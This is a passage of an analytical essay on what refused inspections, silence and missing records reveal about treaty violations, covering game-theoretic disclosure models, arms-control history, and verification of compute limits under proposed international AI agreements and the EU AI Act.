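This simplifies to $T^2 + 2T - 1 = 0$, which gives $T = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41.

About 71% of parties now stay silent, and most of them have no records to show. The silent parties' average quality is 0.41, not far below the overall average of 0.5, and only 14% of them are violators, compared with 10% of all parties, so parties with bad records can hide among those with none. Deleting the records is even safer, because nobody can find them later.

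This is why a duty to keep records matters so much. If only 10% of parties lack records, the threshold falls to about 0.24 and the share of violators among the silent parties rises to 32%. It also helps if inspectors can find out whether the evidence exists. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. An inventory of a party's logs could therefore be useful even if the party doesn't disclose the logs.

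Disclosure costs and missing records can also occur together. If half of all parties have no records and disclosure costs the others 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.63 and only 12% of silent parties are violators. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both problems as a cost that the party knows and outsiders can only estimate. Having no evidence is equivalent to an infinite cost. The threshold of 0.41 would therefore also apply if every party had records but half had secrets they would never reveal.

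Bertomeu and colleagues also tested their model on company managers' earnings forecasts. Many contained bad news, which managers would have withheld if disclosure cost every firm the same. The forecasts fitted a model in which the cost is high on average and varies widely between firms. If governments differ as much in what they lose by disclosure, a compliant state with valuable secrets may refuse inspection while a state with a worse record but little else to hide admits inspectors.

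### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also requires an audience that interprets silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver had to act without knowing anything the sender withheld. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

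A small error by the audience is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose disclosure is free and everyone has records, but inspectors rate silent parties at 0.3. Everyone below 0.3 then stays silent. Their true average is 0.15, half the rating the inspectors give them.

Arms inspectors seldom learn what a refusal concealed, so they rarely get the kind of feedback that helped the receivers in the experiment. But the experiment does not show that inspectors are generally too trusting. American analysts were too sceptical of Iraq, and the senders in the experiment had no military secrets to protect and no enemies to deter, so the receivers had little reason to excuse their silence.

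### Innocent reasons to refuse

A weak state that fears an attack may not want to prove it is unarmed. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. Inspections are cheap and perfectly reliable. Some possible leaders of the big power would never attack and some always would, but "opportunistic" leaders would attack only if they thought the small state was probably unarmed. An unarmed state therefore refuses inspections to keep these leaders uncertain, which Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt".

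An armed state may also refuse, even though its weapons might deter an attack, because revealing them could provoke one. In the model, the big power fears that the small state's leader is a "crazy" type who might share the weapons with terrorists. If the small state reveals its weapons, the big power may conclude that the leader is that type and attack. Armed and unarmed states can therefore both refuse, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the refusal is no evidence of whether the state has weapons.

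Baliga and Sjöström find that this ambiguity can even make the world safer. A state already protected by doubt about whether it is armed has less reason to build real weapons, whereas inspections would expose an unarmed state and encourage it to arm. But an opportunistic leader may attack a state that turns out to be armed, a mistake that inspections would have prevented.

Under the same conditions, the model also has a stable outcome in which the small state always reveals its capabilities, so it does not show that ambiguity is inevitable. That outcome would be the only stable one if the big power did not greatly fear weapons in the wrong hands. The argument fits Iraq in 2002 much better than a state that nobody is threatening to invade.

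Access can also expose weaknesses that have nothing to do with the suspected violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections have to reveal enough to detect cheating without giving the other side a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, so the states make no agreement.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An outsider might have wrongly suspected that Britain was refusing inspections to hide too many weapons.

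Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that Saddam obstructed inspections because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him, and that investigators after the war gave too much weight to his wish to deter Iran. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sensitive places such as his palaces and the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access to it.

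But Coe and Vaynman mainly explain why states do not make agreements. A state that has freely joined an agreement has presumably decided that its inspections are safe enough. If the state later refuses inspections on security grounds, the excuse is more believable when something has changed, as it had for Iran after the attacks of June 2025, than when the state knew of the risk before it signed.

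### What happens when the rule is announced

Suppose a treaty announces that inspectors will give every silent party a rating of 0. If disclosing reduces a party's payoff by 0.2, parties disclose whenever their quality is above 0.2 rather than 0.4, so inspectors see the records of another fifth of all parties. Silence also becomes stronger evidence of a violation, because half of the parties that still refuse are violators, up from a quarter. The other half are compliant, with qualities between 0.1 and 0.2, but still receive the worst rating.

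If disclosure is free but half of all parties have no records, the rule makes silence uninformative about compliance. Every party with records discloses them, since even a poor record is better than a rating of 0. The only silent parties are those without records, and 10% of them are violators, the same as in the whole population. The presumption may still be a useful incentive, but it is false for nine out of ten of the parties it applies to.

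Over time, the rule should also change who has records. Compliant parties gain the most from being able to prove what they did, so they will take more care to keep their logs, and fewer of the parties without logs will be innocent. This works only if the treaty sets out the rule before the period it covers, because a later rule cannot encourage parties to keep logs that are already gone.

Violators may respond by forging records, a possibility the unravelling argument excludes by assuming that nobody can lie. Suppose inspectors catch 40% of forgeries, and a forged log earns a violator a rating of 0.8 if it passes and a penalty of 1 if it is caught. Forgery is then worth 0.08 on average. When disclosure lowered a party's payoff by 0.2 and inspectors rated silent parties at their true average, silence was worth 0.2, so the violator would have stayed silent. Under the announced rule silence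 is worth nothing, so the violator does better to forge.

Something similar may have happened at the Moscow laboratory, where an open refusal would have put RUSADA's reinstatement at risk and someone altered the data instead. A treaty that penalises silence therefore needs a good way to authenticate records, because otherwise it will mainly benefit parties that can forge them well.

The rule also harms compliant parties with valuable secrets. A party with a quality of 0.9 and secrets worth 0.8 would disclose to avoid a rating of 0, but end up with only 0.1. If its secrets are worth more than 0.9, it stays silent and is treated as a violator. A state that foresees this may refuse to join the treaty. A weak state that relied on doubt for its defence might join but build the weapons that the inspections were meant to prevent.

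### Offering a cheaper way to answer

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by reducing the harm from disclosure instead of increasing the penalty for silence. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellite detection. The United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and other secrets. Coe and Vaynman report that the treaty the two governments concluded in 1987 instead provided for a sensor at one missile factory, which would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

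Suppose a method like this cuts the cost of answering from 0.2 to 0.05. By the same equation as before, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the average quality of silent parties falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Every compliant party now answers, so a silent party is certain to be a violator. Before the offer, the chance was 25%. The inspectors have removed the innocent reason for withholding records without learning anything new about any particular party's records.

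That certainty depends on everyone being able to use the method. If just 10% of parties cannot, because they have no records or because the method would still expose something vital, the threshold rises to 0.29 and only 27% of silent parties are violators. Silent parties with poor records are then mixed with parties that have innocent reasons for silence. Inspectors therefore need to ask whether a party could have accepted the offer before they infer much from its refusal. The party's reply is also evidence. A party that explains what the sensor would expose and suggests another test may well have a real secret. Inspectors have much more reason to suspect a party that rejects every method without proposing its own.

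## Missing compute records and disabled chip attestation in AI agreements

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force lets inspectors check AI training. The United States and China agreed at a September summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports that American AI companies will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December under a domestic accord with the White House (*White House says AI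 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think practical arrangements between the United States and China still need research and testing (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

The international rules discussed here are therefore proposals. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. A technical body would coordinate the inspections under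 an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

### What each record can show

The draft relies first on an inventory. Each member must register its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. A chip that disappears between updates is more suspicious than one missing from the first register, because nobody has a complete list to start from. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them, so a government might honestly overlook some of the rest.

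A job log records which programs ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors can test it by running a sample of the jobs again on computers that both sides trust. Electricity meters provide a rougher check on how heavily the chips were used. Inspectors could also use the method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and later compare this raw evidence of chip use with the operator's claims.

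In chip attestation, a chip uses a secret key it holds to sign a report on its identity, state or use, and inspectors check the signature with a matching public key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the H100 especially relevant because its protected area for running code is on the AI chip, but rates this kind of attestation as needing more research before regulators could depend on it. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report warns that current chips do not protect their keys well enough against a well-resourced attacker. A valid signature is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. If the chip was never required to report, a missing signature is also weak evidence of a violation.

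Records matter more for computation than for nuclear material. When a nuclear plant's accounts don't add up, the IAEA can measure its stock again, although this is slow and costly (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Inspectors cannot measure last month's calculations again, so they need records from the time, people who were there or the trained model itself.

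### What a party has to keep

A gap in these records means little unless a rule specifies what the party must keep, for how long and with what backup. Some verification methods need stored training data or users' prompts, which may include medical records or classified material. Baker and colleagues suggest that the storage period could be as short as a few days, especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. After that period, a missing prompt would be evidence only that the operator followed the rule. Expense is a poor excuse for deleting prompts early, because Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them.

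A treaty could reduce the conflict between privacy and inspection by requiring operators to keep a fingerprint of each record for longer than the record. *AI Identity* (2026) describes logs in which every entry contains a cryptographic reference to the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry undetected. If the operator also sent inspectors the latest fingerprint each day, the inspectors could detect tampering like that at the Moscow laboratory, including whether the operator had altered or shortened the log, without seeing its contents. They could not use the fingerprints to restore a deleted record.

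Existing laws do not go this far. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish safety documents and, if they remove secrets from them, to keep the full versions for five years.

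None of these duties requires a data centre to record what each chip did. The European logs cover how a high-risk system behaves in use, and a developer can document its training computation as a single total. A company that lost a month of job logs today might not have broken any of these laws, although a foreseeable lawsuit could create a duty to preserve the logs under Rule 37(e).

### How much training a gap could hide

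Inspectors can calculate the most that a gap could conceal before they consider why it exists. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but training software seldom keeps it fully busy. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs

$$989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP a day}$$

A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chip-days. A gap of 300 chip-days could account for only about 1% of the run. If 1,000 chips went unmonitored for 30 days, the gap would be 30,000 chip-days, just enough for the whole run.

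Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years, or about 11,700 chip-days, to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast as 16-bit operations and which the draft agreement counts at full value. At that rate, 1,000 unmonitored chips could complete a banned run in about 12 days, though different assumptions would change this figure considerably.

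| Limit in the draft | Chip-days at 16-bit, 40% utilisation | Chip-days at 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP: approval and monitoring begin | 290 | 120 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP: ban on further training of existing models | 2,900 | 1,200 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP: ban on all training runs | 29,000 | 11,700 |

The table also shows that 300 missing chip-days could conceal a run just large enough to need approval. A hundred such gaps could together conceal a banned run, so inspectors should keep a running total of missing chip-days for each party.

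*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar approach called compute accounting. The operator declares its jobs, inspectors check them, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors can then rule out a banned run on the declared chips without deciding whether the operator had a good excuse for the unaccounted chip-hours.

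This accounting can also produce a gap when no record is missing. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 30 days at 40% utilisation and the operator declares every job. Inspectors don't know the true utilisation, so they cautiously assume 50%. The declared jobs then account for only 24,000 of the 30,000 chip-days, and the other 6,000 appear to have gone to undeclared jobs. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can achieve in practice, and giving technical help to those that fall short.

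### Innocent failures

Large clusters break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or roughly one for every 2,100 chip-days. Most were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would have about 14 interruptions in a 30-day month. If each one stopped an eight-chip server from reporting for a whole day, about 110 chip-days of records would be missing. Ordinary faults would therefore explain very little of the 30,000 chip-days missing if all 1,000 chips stopped reporting for the month.

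They could explain a gap of the same length in chip-days at a much bigger site. With 100,000 chips, the same faults would leave about 11,000 chip-days unrecorded every month, nearly enough for a banned run on the draft's assumptions. Innocent gaps grow with the size of the cluster but the treaty limit does not, so a fixed allowance for missing records would be too strict for the largest data centres or too generous for small ones. (Meta counted interrupted training, not lost logs. A bad software update could stop every chip from reporting while they all continued to work.)

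The pattern of the gap therefore matters as much as its size. Hardware faults are usually scattered across servers and days, whereas a large training run needs many chips working together, normally with fast connections between them. A month-long gap from 1,000 connected chips is much more consistent with training than the same number of missing chip-days spread over dozens of sites. This test may become less useful if training across several data centres improves, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

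Timing helps to show whether attestation failed by accident or was disabled deliberately. If it stops on the day of a software update, both at this operator and at others that installed the update, the update is the obvious explanation. If it stops at one site just after inspectors ask about that site, coincidence is harder to believe, as with the deletions at the Moscow laboratory.

An operator may also switch attestation off for a good reason, such as replacing faulty equipment. The draft requires 14 days' notice before a member moves AI chips, but Article VII, on monitoring their use, has no similar rule for planned outages. Adding one would make an unannounced outage stronger evidence of wrongdoing, because compliant operators could easily announce their maintenance.

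Surviving power records can cancel or strengthen the suspicion raised by missing compute records. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a banned run at 5%, and 1,000 connected chips then send no reports for a month. If such a gap is ten times as likely when there was a banned run, it raises the probability to about 34%. Suppose also that 50% of compliant operators with such a gap would have had idle chips, but only 5% of violators would. An electricity meter reading that shows idle chips then brings the probability back to 5%. A reading near full power raises it from 34% to only 50%, because a compliant data centre with a broken log might well have been busy answering customers' questions.

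Power data cannot easily distinguish those customers' work from a training run. Baker and colleagues explain that the number of operations per unit of electricity depends on factors such as the type of work, the temperature and the wear on the chip. A meter reading may therefore leave a "menu of options", with one total for operations if the chips were training and another if they were running a finished model. The operator could show the results of one of those options. If the meter data vanished for the same hours as the job log, inspectors would need to know whether the two systems shared a power supply or an administrator. Two independent systems would rarely fail together by chance, although a fire could destroy both at once.

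### Two presumptions in the draft treaty

Under Article II of the MIRI draft, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption about purpose spares the accuser from proving what a government or company intended, which was the hardest part of the genocide cases at the ICJ. It does not help the accuser prove that any training took place.

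The presumption would often be factually false. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and Scher and colleagues say they set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. They chose a strict limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That uncertainty justifies a ban on large runs, but a company that slightly exceeded the limit to build a better translation tool would not have been trying to create superintelligence.

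The EU's AI Act contains a milder presumption. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have the advanced capabilities that bring extra duties, but the developer can argue that its model does not pose the relevant risks. The draft treaty lets a developer seek permission beforehand, for instance for medical technology, but provides no such defence afterwards. The treaty's consequences are also much more severe, because Article XII permits members to take military action as a last resort against activities aimed at superintelligence.

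The presumption about purpose becomes dangerous if people use it to fill a gap in the evidence. In the example above, 1,000 silent chips working at full power left a 50% chance of a banned run. Article II cannot raise that figure, because the article applies only if the run happened. Inspectors would need to report the probability of the run separately from the purpose the treaty assigns to it.

The draft's other presumption, in Article V.7, is that broken chips still work until the technical body certifies their destruction. Members may not destroy them without supervision, which would prevent unprovable destruction of the kind Iraq carried out in 1991. An operator can easily comply by leaving a dead chip on a shelf until inspectors come, so failing to produce one would be fairly suspicious.

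But a broken chip should not also count as evidence of computation. Suppose 200 of a site's 10,000 chips fail just after one register and await destruction for 90 days. They computed nothing in that time, but on paper they represent 18,000 chip-days, more than 60% of a banned run even at 40% utilisation. Power records could help to confirm that they did no work. The presumption is useful for tracking where chips are, but when inspectors calculate how much training a gap could hide, they should leave out chips they have seen to be dead. The article also has no exception for chips lost in a fire or flood, so the annex on destruction would need to explain what remains of the chips an operator must show.

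### Switching off what inspectors cannot verify

Article VII.3 requires neither an inference nor a presumption. If the technical body decides that its methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" about some hardware, the operator must switch it off, and inspectors must continually verify that it stays off. The inspectors do not have to decide whether the operator hid a training run or had a faulty sensor. Article VII.3 reduces the danger directly, whereas paragraph 19 of the nuclear safeguards agreement leads to a report to the Security Council. An honest operator can also accept the shutdown without admitting anything.

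The cost of a mistake is also limited. At $2 an hour for each chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in one estimate, switching off 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $1.4 million. A wrong finding that a state had tried to build superintelligence could do far more harm. But at a site with 100,000 chips, the shutdown would cost almost $5 million a day, and a hospital or a government might depend on the site's services.

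Baker and colleagues would therefore use such pauses more sparingly. They first list a request for clarification, a closer investigation and more intrusive checks, and they describe switching off clusters as an emergency measure for extreme cases. The draft treaty requires a shutdown whenever assurance is insufficient. The disagreement depends partly on how quickly a hidden run could finish. If 1,000 chips can complete one in 12 days, inspectors cannot spend a month exchanging letters while the chips keep running. For a gap of 300 chip-days at a site that is reporting normally again, a request for clarification seems enough.

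"Sufficient assurance" is also vague, and a country could exploit that to shut down a rival's data centres. The draft guards against abuse by giving every member of the Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions. On a plain reading, however, the United States and China could each use that veto to keep their own unverified hardware running, which would exempt the two countries whose training matters most.

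Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. They are much less confident about finding small undeclared facilities, and Article VII.3 has no effect on those until someone locates them.

Switching chips off also cannot undo a training run that finished during the gap, because the trained model would already exist and the operator could have copied it elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips did, for example by checking the jobs on either side of the gap, visiting the site and interviewing staff. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, according to Baker and colleagues, so a lost log would rarely be the only source of information. But most other sources depend on the operator or its government letting inspectors in.

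## Refused inspectors and trade secrecy in AI agreements

A developer or government that has fully complied with an AI agreement may still have good reasons to refuse inspectors. A chemical plant can cover a secret machine during a visit, but the most valuable thing in a data centre may be a file containing an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights make up most of the model, so a rival who copies them gets it without paying to develop it. The same site may also hold the developer's training methods, military work and customers' data. Those customers have not signed the agreement, and the operator may have promised them privacy.

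### What compliance data can expose

Inspectors may also learn things they never asked about. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. Monitors checking a declared run might want to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how busy they are. With that information, they could work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even brief reports can leak information. A series of chip attestations may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

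Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a military that depends on AI chips will also not want a rival to know where they all are. Iran's reluctance to reveal the location of its uranium shows how serious that concern can become after an attack.

Inspectors themselves are also a risk to trade secrets. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who build leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They present this gap as a problem for recruiting and keeping staff, but it also threatens secrecy, because an inspector who has studied one company's training methods could be working for its competitor the following year.

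These are strong reasons for a compliant party to refuse unrestricted access, so such a refusal is weak evidence of a violation. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected party must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they should not have seen. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state, and he expects some information to leak whatever the design.

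A well-tested filter that kept secrets out of inspection results would also make refusals more informative, because a party that turned it down would have lost its best excuse. Until then, a violator can cite every conceivable leak as a reason to refuse. Inspectors can test such a claim by asking what a method would reveal beyond whether the party is complying, and whether rivals already know it. Harack and colleagues observe that if a rival's intelligence has already uncovered a secret, an inspection that exposes it does no further harm.

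### Access under the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows developers the least secrecy before a training run begins. Under Article IV.2, a developer planning a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP must report all its code and training data. The technical body's staff may examine the data under supervision, with their access logged and safeguards against copying, and inspectors may not take any storage devices away. If the developer withholds too much, the technical body can refuse permission for the run.

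This is a sensible way to treat trade secrets, because the developer can keep its data private by giving up the run, and nobody has to guess what the data would have shown. But inspectors for the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, so either country could demand data to delay a competitor or study its methods. The rule also doesn't affect a run that the developer never declares.

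Article VII.5 allows lighter physical access at sites that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring in place of foreign visitors. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but inspectors must still be able to rule out dangerous AI work. This concession removes an innocent reason to refuse inspectors, but it also gives governments a reason to describe ordinary data centres as sensitive, so the treaty would need a test for which sites qualify.

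For suspicions that arise later, Article XI gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which Scher and colleagues considered too slow for AI. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can seek a challenge inspection under Article X. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors. A country need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year, so refusing a 21st would not break the rules and should not count against it.

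Even these deadlines are too long to stop a banned run at a large site. On the draft's assumptions, 5,000 H100s could complete one in under two and a half days. An inspection a week later might establish what happened, but Daley points out that detection after someone has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning". Preventing such a run would depend on the continuous monitoring in Article VII.

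The draft does not provide for any inference from a refused inspection. A refusal would break the duty to grant access in Article X, and the council could respond by adding monitoring, requiring the surrender of chips or calling for sanctions. Article XII permits military action as a last resort, but it requires "credible evidence" of activities that are aimed at superintelligence and violate certain articles. Article X is not one of those articles, so a refusal is not enough by itself. But the draft does not define credible evidence, and a government that wanted to attack could argue that the refusal qualified.

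### Who can block an inspection

In the November 2025 version, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that begins as the United States and China. If either country suspects the other, the suspected country can block the inspection by voting no. Because the council has not called an inspection, that country has no duty under Article X to open the site and has not formally refused anything. Either country could also block an inspection of an ally. The arrangement might be permanent, since MIRI described the council in May 2026 as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

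A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under this draft, a council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states can approve an inspection by majority vote. A suspected member could not block an inspection alone, but nothing in the text stops it from voting. If all 15 members took part, the accuser would need eight votes, so allies could help the suspect just by abstaining. The Chemical Weapons Convention is tougher, because an inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, and the accused state may not take part in that vote.

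The two versions also differ in who sees the results, which affects how reasonable a refusal would be. In the web version, the inspecting agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. Under Article X.4 of the November text, the technical body gives the United States and China everything it receives and "does not filter or withhold information". Article X.3 requires challenge inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but this limit does not cover the monitoring data and declarations that the technical body routinely collects. This full sharing is the opposite of what Daley recommends, though Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for it, since neither country would trust an intermediary to decide what it may see. But it means that a third country with valuable secrets could reasonably object to monitoring under the November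 text and accept the same monitoring under the web version.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in the computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, without a council vote. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation for chemical weapons, where there is no public record of a challenge inspection against any state, including those without powerful patrons. An automatic trigger would spare governments the embarrassment of a mistaken accusation. It would also produce false alarms, because hardware faults can cause gaps in the data, and each false alarm would expose a compliant site to inspectors.

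### The European Commission's access powers

The European Union already has a system for demanding access from AI companies, though it regulates their models rather than checking whether states comply with a treaty. The AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models under Article 91 and evaluate the models under Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines under Article 101 for failing to grant it.

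*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what this access can include. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission may ask for a model's source code and weights and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and the regulation does not cap access at that level. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not justify taking the weights to answer a question that it could answer by querying the model.

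Secrecy mainly determines who else may see the material. Outside experts who work for the Commission must keep it confidential and have adequate security, and the Commission checks their links to the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent but has no veto, whereas a state under the draft treaty can reject an inspector. In a case that may lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its secrecy claim for each document, supply a redacted copy and describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This resembles an adverse inference, but it concerns only whether the document is secret, not whether the company broke the AI Act.

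One provision conflicts with Daley's advice by allowing the Commission to require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This is reasonable because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. But without a log, the developer cannot check what the evaluators looked at or copied. To protect both sides, an independent party could keep a sealed log until the evaluation was over.

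The Commission can fine a company for failing to provide access without drawing any inference from the refusal. In urgent cases it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it makes a prima facie finding that the company broke the act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A refusal might be enough for the prima facie finding, but it would be poor evidence of the risk, because a company with a harmless model could also refuse access to protect its weights.

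### A mixed civilian and military data centre

Suppose a state has declared a data centre with 20,000 H100s. A company uses 15,000 of them for commercial work, and the army uses the other 5,000. An employee reports that someone carried out a banned training run there last month. Inspectors put the chance of this at 15% and ask to enter, but the state refuses because of the military work.

That refusal is only weak evidence of a violation. If 90% of violators and 75% of compliant states would keep foreigners out of such a building, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the probability of a violation rises to about 17%. The inspectors therefore offer four other ways to answer the question.

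The inspectors first ask for power readings. These reveal relatively little, especially if rivals can already estimate the site's electricity use from satellites. If the state fears that a sudden rise would reveal a military operation, it could release the army's figures after a delay. The readings would nearly settle the matter if they showed idle chips, but not if they were near full power.

The second offer is sealed sampling, which adapts a scheme that Harack and colleagues describe. Equipment in the data centre's network produces a cryptographic commitment to each piece of data, a short code that makes later changes to the data detectable without revealing it. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the state opens them inside a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. A program there tests the records, and only the result leaves the building.

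The sample can be very small. A banned run on 1,000 of the 20,000 chips for 30 days would account for 5% of the site's 14.4 million chip-hours. If inspectors opened 60 chip-hours at random, the chance of including at least one from the run would be

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

This assumes the program can recognise the run from a single hour of data. The sample must also cover the army's chips, because a violator could otherwise hide the run there. Many samples could still reveal something about military work, so the two sides would need to agree on a limit.

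The third offer is neutral inspectors, from countries that are neither the host nor the accuser. There is some precedent for using them when relations are hostile. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification arrangements in arms agreements. International bodies ran only 21% of all the arrangements, but they were responsible for 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. These numbers are small, and they do not show whether the inspections worked. Neutral inspectors answer the objection to foreign spies only if they do not hand everything they learn to the host's rivals.

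Finally, the inspectors offer to rerun declared jobs on trusted computers, with the company's code and data staying inside the neutral data centre. This could account for most of the commercial chips' time, but it would not rule out a banned run by the army. The army's 5,000 chips provide 150,000 chip-days in a month, about five times what a banned run needs at 40% utilisation. Rerunning the commercial work would therefore be useful mainly alongside sampling from the military side.

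Now suppose the state rejects all four offers and proposes nothing else. If 75% of violators and 15% of compliant states would do so, the likelihood ratio for the whole episode is 5, and the probability of a banned run rises from 15% to about 47%. A single policy of keeping outsiders away from military computers could explain all four refusals, so a compliant state that rejects one offer is likely to reject the others. An analyst who treated the refusals as separate pieces of evidence, giving each a ratio of 2 and multiplying, would mistakenly get a ratio of 16 and a probability of 74%.

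The 47% also depends on the offers being practical. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They think the network equipment might take only months to build. If nobody had installed it before the suspected run, the state would have no sealed records to open. If the neutral data centre did not exist either, rerunning the company's jobs would expose its code to whoever owned the computers. If 40% of compliant states then rejected every offer, the ratio would fall to about 1.9 and the probability to 25%.

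The site's history also matters. Under the draft, members should avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. A state that moved its army's work into the building after the employee's report would have created its own excuse. A state whose army had already worked there for years before the treaty would have a better case, especially if it had told the other members and asked for lighter access under Article VII.5.

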